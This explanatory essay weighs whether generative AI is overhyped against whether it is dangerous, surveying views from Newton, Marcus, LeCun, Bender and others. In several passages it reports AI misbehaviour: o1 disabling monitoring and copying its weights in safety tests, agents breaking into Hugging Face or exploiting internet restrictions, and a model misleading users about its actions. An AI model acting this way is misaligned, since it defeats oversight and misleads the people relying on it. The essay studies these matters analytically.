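# Whether generative AI is overhyped and whether it is dangerous: can the two questions be separated?

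## The two questions and what it would mean to separate them

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code after learning patterns from large collections of existing material. It became a subject of public discussion in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the number of people using general-purpose AI systems at almost a billion. Since ChatGPT's release, people have argued about whether the technology's makers and admirers claim too much for it, and about the harm it may do. They often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. They reason that if the systems are mostly marketing, there is little to fear, and that if the systems are frightening, they must be powerful. Whether these inferences hold depends on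 what "overhyped" and "dangerous" mean, and on what it means to separate the two questions.

The two questions are harder to separate because the word "AI" covers facial-recognition software, self-driving cars and chatbots. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) criticizes people for making claims about AI's capacities and dangers without specifying which systems they mean. Most of the current dispute is about large language models and the products that companies build around them.

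### How a large language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. After "she put the kettle on the", a decent model gives "stove" a much higher probability than "senator".

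The training procedure then computes a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. This cycle repeats for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about geography, and the network learns any of these because they help to predict text.

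The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, can replace the raters.

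Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model that didn't write out intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and gave a justification. A model that did considered pencils, candles and coffee beans before choosing the coffee bean.

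So far the output is only text. Engineers turn a model into an agent by adding software that treats some of that text as commands, such as searching the web, editing a file or placing an order. The software carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something breaks. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of the first stage of training, but a much less complete description of a finished system whose output can change files and move money.

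### Two charges of hype

Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, instead counts a claim about performance as hype if neither reproducible experiments nor mathematical theory supports it. She also counts loose description, such as writing that a model understands language when it has scored well on a multiple-choice test.

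The two definitions can classify the same claim differently. Suppose a company announces, without having run any trials, that its model drafts sound contracts, and a later trial confirms it. The announcement is hype by Thais's definition but not by Blix and Glimmer's, because the claim was true. Blix and Glimmer's definition is more useful for a comparison with danger because it depends on what the system can do, not on what the speaker had grounds to believe.

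On either definition, hype is a gap between what people claim about a system and what it can do, so an overhyped system is not necessarily weak. Thais recalls Elon Musk's 2015 remark that self-driving was almost a solved problem. The cars fell short of that claim, but they could still travel at motorway speed. People can also underclaim, describing a system as weaker than it is, and some may underclaim about a product while others overhype it.

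All of this concerns capability. A second criticism accepts the capability but disputes its significance, meaning how much it changes work, the economy or society once people use it. Coyne (2026) distinguishes the two in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, where she traces hype to uncertainty about what a technology will be able to do or about how those abilities will affect the world. For example, a bank may have a model that writes competent credit memos but still save very little if a human has to check every line.

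Fortune (2026) reported two findings that show how the two charges of hype can be judged separately. Research by the AI company Anthropic found its model theoretically capable of tasks in law, finance and management. Yet unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026. Youth unemployment changes for many reasons, so the drop is poor evidence about AI either way. But both findings could be correct, and someone who accepted both would reject the first charge while keeping an open mind on the second.

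Warnings can also be hype. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that words such as "think" and "understand" invite people to infer abilities that a system lacks, and it lists talk of an existential threat alongside the belief that chatbots are becoming sentient. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* adds that panic about AI as a single, increasingly independent agent supports the story companies tell about their products. These are reasons to test a warning as strictly as an advertisement, but not to assume that it is wrong.

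Complaints like this were already being made in March 1985, when the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in *Popular Computing*, criticized most press coverage of AI for its slogans. She worried that inflated promises would make real progress look insignificant, in other words that hype would lead to underclaiming.

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at a 1984 research conference on the fear that disappointed expectations would end in an "AI Winter", a collapse of funding and interest. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public. He described their exaggerated fears as the flip side of their exaggerated expectations, but warned the researchers against dismissing them. Some of the fears did not depend on very clever machines, since, as he pointed out, governments could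 already use large databases to harass people.

### What "dangerous" covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths both come to ten expected deaths, though few people would feel the same about them. Two critics can therefore both call a technology dangerous when one means small harms that happen every day and the other means a catastrophe that may never happen.

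Some harms come from systems being wrong or unfair in ordinary use. An LLM can invent a fact or a reference in fluent prose, and a reader may trust it and act on it. Thais also points to bias that models pick up from internet text. Facial recognition, a different technology, has a similar problem. Blix and Glimmer cite 2018 research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on its unequal error rates, which are serious because a false match can lead to a false arrest.

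In misuse, by contrast, a person intends the harm and uses the system to help cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. It also describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds those novices back.

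An AI agent that misreads an instruction can accidentally delete records or send money before anyone notices. The more steps it takes alone, the fewer chances a person has to step in. The extreme case is loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, could come from such failures or from misuse.

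Lost jobs and lower wages fit the list awkwardly. For these harms, danger and significance look like almost the same question, since a technology that changes work very little cannot displace many workers. Blix and Glimmer disagree even here, arguing that an employer can use the threat of replacement to hold wages down with a tool that does the job worse than the worker does.

### Four positions

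Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, and each has a public defender.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Overhyped** | Emily Bender, linguist: "AI" is a sales label, and the immediate risks deserve the attention | Yann LeCun, computer scientist: LLMs are a dead end, and fears of extinction are wrong |
| **Not overhyped** | Casey Newton, technology journalist: the systems are real, and so is the danger | Marc Andreessen, investor: AI will do great good, and doom is highly improbable |

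Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports Bender's comments that "AI" as companies use it "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies" and that she is more concerned about immediate risks than about harm to humanity as a whole. The only evidence for Newton's cell is the line "evidence is mounting that it's real and dangerous". Marcus quotes that line in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* to reject the choice it presents, because he thinks the systems are both overrated and risky.

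In April, Brown University (2026) reported that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sees the LLM approach as essentially a dead end. A month later, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that he called talk of extinction "extremely destructive". That position is narrower than saying AI is not dangerous, and he also called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster", if an unofficial interview summary, Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), quotes him correctly.

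Andreessen's placement is the least certain of the four. His optimism about what AI can do is taken from a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, and may have shifted since. On danger, *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares his opinions with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who forecasts that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with human intentions, could improve itself and kill everyone. The paper traces their disagreement to whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content and whether the story of an AI's escape is coherent. Neither question is about how well current systems perform, so two people could agree about every test score and still disagree on both.

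Bender and LeCun are in opposite columns of the table, although neither finds the extinction scenario credible. They are in different columns because each has a different kind of harm in mind. If the columns were labelled "likely to cause unfair decisions" or "likely to escape control" instead, a person could change columns without changing any beliefs.

### Three senses of independence

Someone who says that the two questions are separate might mean any of three things. Suppose a used-car dealer promises that a car will do 200 kilometres an hour, and the buyer doubts the promise and also wonders about the brakes.

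The two questions are logically independent if no answer to one entails an answer to the other. A slow car can have good brakes or bad ones, and so can a fast car. All four combinations of yes and no answers are consistent, so the general questions are easy to separate in this sense. This is a weak result, and it can fail for more specific questions. For example, if no system can plan an attack on a power grid, no system will carry out an attack that it planned itself.

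Evidential independence is more demanding. It means that learning the answer to one question leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so P(dangerous | overhyped) = P(dangerous). The colour of the car and the state of its brakes are normally independent in this way. The dealer's claims about its speed and its brakes probably aren't, because a buyer who catches him lying about the speed has reason to doubt what he said about the brakes.

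People who think evidence of AI hype bears on whether AI is dangerous disagree about whether it makes harm more or less likely. LeCun, in remarks carried by French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, compares LLMs to the printing press, which spreads knowledge but doesn't generate it, and says that blocking them as dangerous is "medieval obscurantist". In this argument, modest capability is a reason for calm. An essay for the LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy, argues the reverse, that a crisis is likely because people overestimate AI and this mistake is feeding a financial bubble. Both could be right about the particular harm they discuss. Evidence of hype would then lower the probability that an AI escapes control and raise the probability of a financial crash.

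Two questions are practically independent if the right action on one is the same whatever the answer to the other. For example, a sensible car buyer has the brakes inspected whether or not the car is fast. Blix and Glimmer claim this kind of independence when they call pushing back against hype "largely orthogonal" to the most pressing issues. They point to a US State Department programme that, by their account, uses AI to find non-citizens whose speech displeases the government and cancel their visas. They would oppose the programme whether or not the tool is accurate, because it punishes people for their speech either way, though an inaccurate tool would also punish some bystanders.

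They also argue that the errors make such a tool more effective at frightening people, because nobody can tell who will be next. Accuracy therefore affects the harm, so the two questions are not evidentially independent in their own example, though they remain practically independent. Practical independence does not hold for every decision. For example, whether to hold back a model because it might help a novice make a pathogen depends directly on whether the model can provide that help.

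## The view that danger rises and falls with capability

Many people reason as if every danger from AI depended on capability as directly as the danger in the pathogen example does. Some think the systems are capable and therefore dangerous. Others think companies have exaggerated what the systems can do, and that warnings of catastrophe are more of the same exaggeration. The two groups argue bitterly, but they agree that the degree of danger depends on how much the systems can do.

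Morris (2026), in *VET*, classifies statements about AI on three dimensions: valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (where it is heading). Someone selling AI and someone warning of catastrophe can agree on effectiveness and trajectory and differ only on valence. Because of this overlap, critics can accuse the person giving the warning of serving the seller's interests.

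### Casey Newton's two camps

Casey Newton argued that AI is dangerous because it is capable in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. He had just attended the Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, and noticed a gap between critics outside the industry, who write newsletters and social media posts, and critics who build or study the systems. He summed up the outsiders' view as "AI is fake and sucks" and the insiders' as "AI is real and dangerous", and sided with the insiders.

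Newton used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that could probably support a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year. He admitted that investors sometimes get a whole sector wrong but thought they were right on average. He gave most weight to a file he kept of things people had done with AI that year, such as halving customers' losses to scams at an Australian bank and detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. He concluded that AI would transform human life, with great benefits and harms, and that the best reason to distrust the companies was that they might succeed.

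Users and spending are evidence of demand, which a product can have without being technically capable. The file is better evidence of capability, but it contains only successes, so it can't show how often the same methods fail. Detecting tuberculosis in a recording is also a different task from text prediction, which most of the dispute is about.

Newton then reconstructed the opposing view, that LLMs only predict text and don't understand concepts, so they can't become superintelligent. On this view, making them bigger brings smaller and smaller gains, the limits are permanent, and the investors will never get their money back. He associated this view with Marcus, though he granted that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake. Marcus rejected the choice between the two camps. Willison (2024) passed on a reply by the educator Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics.

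Newton mainly accused the critics of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers raise the upper limit. Marcus had published prompts that two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, failed, but by 2023 the newer GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that developers train new models on the exact examples critics publish, and that the models still fail on slight variations. New problems of the same type would test his explanation. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, added that optimists had also made many wrong forecasts. In 2016, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years.

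Whether a system's worst or best performance matters more depends on who is using it. A hospital that runs a model on every patient needs to know how often it fails, while an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success. If each attempted break-in has an independent 5% chance of working, 100 attempts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Newton's charge is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse.

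His evidence of present harm was also about misuse. Amazon's chief security officer had told the *Wall Street Journal* that attempted attacks on the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or how many of the attackers used generative AI.

Newton also cited OpenAI's safety tests of its model o1. When testers led o1 to expect a shutdown, it tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of cases. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 2% of cases. Newton conceded that OpenAI had left the model free to misbehave. These results are evidence of how a model tends to behave, not of how capable it is. A more capable successor might misbehave less often but would do more damage when it did.

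### Bowman on underclaiming

Bowman (2021) had already made a more careful argument in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, writing from within natural language processing, the field that produced language models. He complained that colleagues, often in reaction to hype, understated what systems could do when they reported how those systems failed.

Some of these reports were out of date. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting text to a reading-comprehension test. The additions didn't fool people, but they lowered the best system's score from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the altered test. It still lost 20 points to the distracting text, but it made only about half as many errors as the 2017 system. Bowman found recent papers that still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

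Ordinary academic delay had a similar effect. Bowman examined ten randomly chosen papers from a 2021 conference, all of which analysed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model of similar design scored 96%. The weaknesses these papers described were therefore those of models that developers had already surpassed.

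Adversarial test sets mislead in another way. To make one, people write questions until they find some that a particular model gets wrong. If the set contains only those questions, the model scores zero however well it does on ordinary ones. A careful human annotator could score zero too. Annotators often disagree on matters of judgement, so a researcher could build a test from only the items on which that annotator differed from the majority.

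Bowman therefore asked anyone reporting a failure to state what kind of model had failed, whether much better models existed, and whether the test was meant to trick the model. He didn't ask for the same details about successes. Developers deliberately carry successes over to the next generation of models and try to remove failures, so reports of failures go out of date faster.

He thought underclaiming left people unprepared for both present and future harms. A company that screens job applicants with a language model can see whether the model is useful. If researchers insist that such systems understand nothing, the company has little reason to trust them when they add, correctly, that the model discriminates. Governments and engineers are also unlikely to prepare for systems that experts say are a long way off.

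Bowman also gave a fuller account than Newton of how capability could lead to catastrophe, drawing on earlier work about AI risk. Whoever controls a highly capable system could become too rich and powerful for anyone to hold to account. A small flaw in a system's learned goals matters more when the system can do more. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable system might try to acquire them. Nobody can simply read a neural network's plans from its weights, so people might notice such problems late. He called none of these arguments conclusive, but thought that even a small risk of a global catastrophe justified a large response.

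Bowman's argument does not imply that danger always rises with capability. He blamed hype for reckless deployment, and saw no reason to think that larger models would lose their racial and gender biases. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, applies his warning to machine translation. In 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system matched professional translators. Critics showed that the experiment was flawed, but by 2025 the claim looked much more reasonable, and anyone who had planned around the rebuttal would have been unprepared.

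### The same argument in 2026

Newton had to rely largely on laboratory tests for evidence that AI agents might misbehave. By the autumn of 2026, there had been incidents outside the laboratory. In the best-known one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compared such reports to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more.

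The more ambitious version of the argument concerns AI that helps build better AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a report published in November by METR, a non-profit research group. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that if this feedback loop runs its course, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

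That measurement is far from enough to justify that expectation. METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which may not reflect progress on messier problems. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check even the doubling. Cotra herself has called for much more concrete evidence. According to Mother Jones, most people who share her fears think such extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

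### Warnings as another form of hype

The opposing argument became popular in May 2023, when hundreds of executives and researchers, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "It makes the product seem more powerful," Bender told The Atlantic for *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023). The article calls the statement a tacit advertisement to investors and adds that companies can use their own warnings to deflect blame, by telling critics that they had begged for regulation. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

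Meredith Whittaker, one of these critics and the president of the messaging service Signal, told The Atlantic that newer models had more data and more parameters (weights) but worked in fundamentally the same way. The article called GPT-4 an incremental improvement. Bowman's rule about dated results applies here too, because a 2023 judgement about GPT-4 is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

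Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that "boosters", who expect AI to solve humanity's problems, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity, hold versions of the same view, because both take the technology's immense power for granted. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* applies this argument to the alarm of September 2026, which began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The article says that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and that they paid little attention to other critics. If AI is not as powerful as boosters and doomers assume, both groups are wrong, but the fact that they share the assumption isn't evidence against it.

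In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this general pattern "criti-hype". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) gives his definition of the term as criticism that both needs hype and feeds on it. The critic accepts the seller's account of what the product can do but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Vice's podcast episode *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all* applies the term to fears that AI will fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

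A clearer example comes from *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its makers claim. The US senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition software would help governments pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. The paper objects that his concern reinforces the manufacturers' claim that their software can read emotions. It also does nothing for job applicants or criminal suspects whom the software misjudges.

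The objection works because the paper gives separate reasons to doubt that the software can read emotions. If the software were accurate, Merkley's warning would be a good one. So critics who call extinction warnings criti-hype also need separate reasons to think that AI lacks the relevant abilities.

### LeCun's argument against language models

In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that a system that writes one token at a time will tend to drift away from a correct answer. Suppose each token has a probability e of introducing an error that later tokens cannot correct. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, this probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500.

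LeCun also argues that text leaves out too much. By watching and handling things, small children learn that unsupported objects fall. He thinks a machine similarly needs to learn from video and other sensory data, building an internal model of the physical world that it can use to plan.

The formula is correct, but its assumption that errors cannot be repaired is doubtful. A model that writes out intermediate steps can propose a wrong answer and then reject it, as one did before settling on the coffee bean in the riddle. An agent can run a program, see it crash and fix it. The argument about text is stronger, but it applies most directly to work in the physical world and much less to breaking into computers, where almost everything the agent deals with is text or code.

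Fears of extinction could be right even if LLMs are a dead end. LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by another route, so if he is right about LLMs, the danger would only come later. He dismisses that danger on the basis of two further claims, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build limits into a machine's goals. Someone could agree with him about LLMs and still reject both claims.

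The TechCentral.ie column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that an LLM can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind. It grants that people might use AI in autonomous weapons, or to design weapons of mass destruction more easily. Such a catastrophe wouldn't require the machine to decide anything.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

The accusation about advertising concerns the speakers' motives, and Kayser-Bril (2026) supports it with a historical comparison in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at a New York hotel and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives avoid regulation in a different way, by directing attention to future dangers instead of casting doubt on present ones.

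In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and Kayser-Bril points out that none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a law aimed at documented problems such as discrimination. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating warnings of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the law. Kayser-Bril has no evidence of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead. But sincere warnings that politicians found convenient could have produced the same events.

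If he is right about the motive, the warnings could still be true. One way to see this is to ask how much a warning should change anyone's mind:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If companies would be equally likely to warn whether or not it was real, the fraction is 1 and the listener's estimate stays at 10%. If they would be four times as likely to warn when the danger was real, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. A commercial motive pushes the fraction towards 1, so the listener should learn less from the warning. The warning would be evidence against the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when the danger was not real.

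Some critics accept this. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces both to some of the same people, including Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It suggests that sounding the alarm was good publicity for them, but allows that they may have believed it. It also says of the online community behind their ideas that having obsessions "does not make them wrong". Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, also separate evaluating a risk from the politics of talking about it. A government that concluded extinction warnings had taken attention away from discrimination would still need to work out how likely extinction was.

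Some evidence also counts against the motive itself. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, and reports that more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. People with no product to sell hold the belief too, then, though their agreement doesn't make the estimate accurate. Some company leaders also held it before they had companies. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes a blog post from February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

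The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter, also checked what the heads of the largest technology companies had said by late 2024. Most were not warning of extinction, which would be surprising if such warnings helped to sell AI. Among current leaders, only Musk stated plainly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played the risk down, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

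This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about particular companies. A start-up that needs billions of dollars has more reason to look world-changing than a company that already sells chips as fast as it can make them. Lovely reports that Altman played down the risk of extinction as OpenAI came closer to profitability. One of Lovely's readers replied that Altman seemed to have used the fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient, and Lovely largely agreed that this may have happened at least once.

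People who deny the danger also have interests. LeCun, whom Lovely describes as one of the loudest promoters of the fear-mongering charge, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. Former employees who speak out may gain podcast appearances, book deals or jobs with campaign groups, according to Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, though Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left. Rejecting claims because of motive alone would rule out nearly everyone in the debate.

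### OpenAI's decisions in September 2026

Actions that cost money are better evidence of motive than words. In September 2026 OpenAI halted training on its most powerful models after an agent used a loophole in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Days later the company dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and occasionally carried on with a task without checking with them, even when that meant using outside tools in risky ways.

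A company that only wanted its products to seem powerful could have issued a frightening press release and launched the model anyway, with little reason to lose sales and training time. Big Technology makes a similar point about the researchers' warnings, saying they would be "a massive failure" as marketing because they encourage politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public.

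But OpenAI may have had motives other than marketing or fear of catastrophe. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product even if it endangers nobody. OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure. Digital Trends notes that Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. OpenAI also hopes to build later models on the same base, so it didn't lose everything it had spent. The cancellation makes pure advertising less likely, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI feared a catastrophe or a lawsuit.

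OpenAI also kept selling its products. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that earlier in the same month the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, which Altman said had a new level of capability and would bring a boom in entrepreneurship and scientific discovery. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile asked the industry to slow down, but Donald Trump, Huang and Zuckerberg did not accept the idea.

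Some commentators see the calls for a slowdown as another corporate scheme. According to Astral Codex Ten, the most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies describe AI as unsafe so that governments will entrust it to a few large, well-connected firms and ban the rest. If so, a company could gain more than it loses by pausing, because its restraint would make it look trustworthy. The theory would be more plausible if OpenAI lobbied for rules that its smaller competitors couldn't meet, and less plausible if the company accepted strict limits on itself.

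Critics have also questioned how independent the outside checks are. Anthropic decides what access METR gets, and Mother Jones reports frustration that the company could announce that AI was speeding up its research while withholding the data. Withholding the data is consistent with protecting real trade secrets, but also with wanting publicity without scrutiny.

Warnings can also work as advertising unintentionally. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus believes that most people who warned of imminent superintelligence meant well, but that they gave LLM companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He thinks governments have since begun to use unreliable systems in war, partly because of claims like these.

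## The view that overrated systems can be dangerous

Marcus fears that unreliable AI systems could accidentally escalate a military conflict and perhaps kill thousands or millions of people. If a commander trusts software that falsely warns of an attack, for example, people may die. Someone can therefore think that companies exaggerate what AI can do and still be frightened of it, because exaggeration is one reason people trust it too much. Critics who share this conclusion disagree about how much correcting the exaggeration would help.

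### Marcus's reply to Newton

The day after Newton's essay appeared, Marcus replied that it rested on a false dichotomy because it assumed that a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous. He gave two counterexamples. Someone who wants propaganda can get it from a system that can't tell fact from fiction, since propaganda doesn't have to be true. An army could also use a system that often invents things to choose its targets, and the system's errors could kill people. Marcus thought armies might soon do this because OpenAI had just announced a collaboration with Anduril, a weapons maker.

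Marcus then set out three beliefs that he considered compatible:

- Developers can't reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) simply by scaling LLMs, which means giving them more data and computing power.
- The business model is doubtful, because LLM companies have no "moat", or lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.
- The tools are already powerful, though unreliable and untrustworthy, and therefore dangerous.

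Marcus uses "AGI" to mean robust, flexible competence across a wide range of tasks and surroundings. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that high test scores don't establish such competence. A system can fall far short of AGI and still be useful to a criminal. An LLM company could also lose money on every customer while fraudsters used its product to write convincing emails. If competition drove prices down, as Marcus expected, the fraud would become cheaper.

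Marcus was confident that scaling was bringing smaller gains, but not confident enough to risk the species on it. He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing immediately, partly because a global treaty tends to take a decade. He accepts Newton's assumption that a much more capable AI would be much more dangerous. He claims only practical independence, meaning that governments should prepare whether he or Newton is right about progress. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he called concern about superintelligence legitimate but said that a good defence must begin with a realistic estimate of how much time is left. Capability therefore still affects how urgent he thinks the preparations are.

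Other critics made the same objection to Newton without sharing Marcus's expectations. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* agrees that AI "can both suck and be dangerous", but calls AGI little more than a science-fiction dream and criticizes Marcus for believing in it. Stiefel's *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* adds that the shortcomings of LLMs are especially dangerous when companies release the models to people who don't know about those shortcomings.

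### Riley's nine groups of sceptics

Newton had presented AI sceptics largely through Marcus. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, sorted the sceptics into nine groups and, for nearly every group, asked whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks.

| Group | Some members | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | LLMs match patterns well but are weak at reasoning and at new kinds of problem |
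| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Kyle Mahowald | Skill with the surface of language doesn't amount to understanding it |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig | Machines can imitate human expression but may damage the culture that depends on it |
| Educators | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Educational technology overpromises, and students may hand over their thinking |
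| Scholars of society | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Abeba Birhane | AI continues a long history of technology as a tool of oppression |
| "Neo-Luddites" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model is bad, and so is the effect on workers |
| Sceptics of AI doom | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI can be useful or harmful, but it isn't powerful enough to kill everyone |
| Technical sceptics | Simon Willison, Colin Fraser | People should understand how the systems work and where they fail |
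| Gary Marcus | Himself | He belongs partly to several other groups |

Riley answered "no" for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites, who think AI may soon be abandoned like the metaverse, but gave no verdict on Marcus. Riley is a sceptic and a friend of Marcus, and he warns that he is generalising, so his list is an insider's impression of the movement. Even so, a computer scientist who wants better AI clearly doesn't belong in the same camp as a novelist who wants less of it.

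The groups also disagree about whether danger depends on capability. Riley, who works in education, points out that if AI were fake, nobody would have to worry about students using it to avoid effortful thinking. That danger exists because the tools do homework well enough to be tempting. Narayanan and Kapoor worry particularly about software that predicts who should get healthcare or who will become a criminal, where the harm can come from a bad prediction.

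### Marcus's position in 2026

Marcus has kept all three beliefs. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he called LLMs useful but said "you can't really align them", meaning developers can't reliably make them behave as people intend. In a New Year interview with the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily (아시아경제), he still thought AGI was possible, but said it would require systems that combine neural networks with older methods based on explicit symbols. He didn't expect AI to cause human extinction, but thought it realistically could cause serious harm through bioterrorism, disinformation or military misjudgement.

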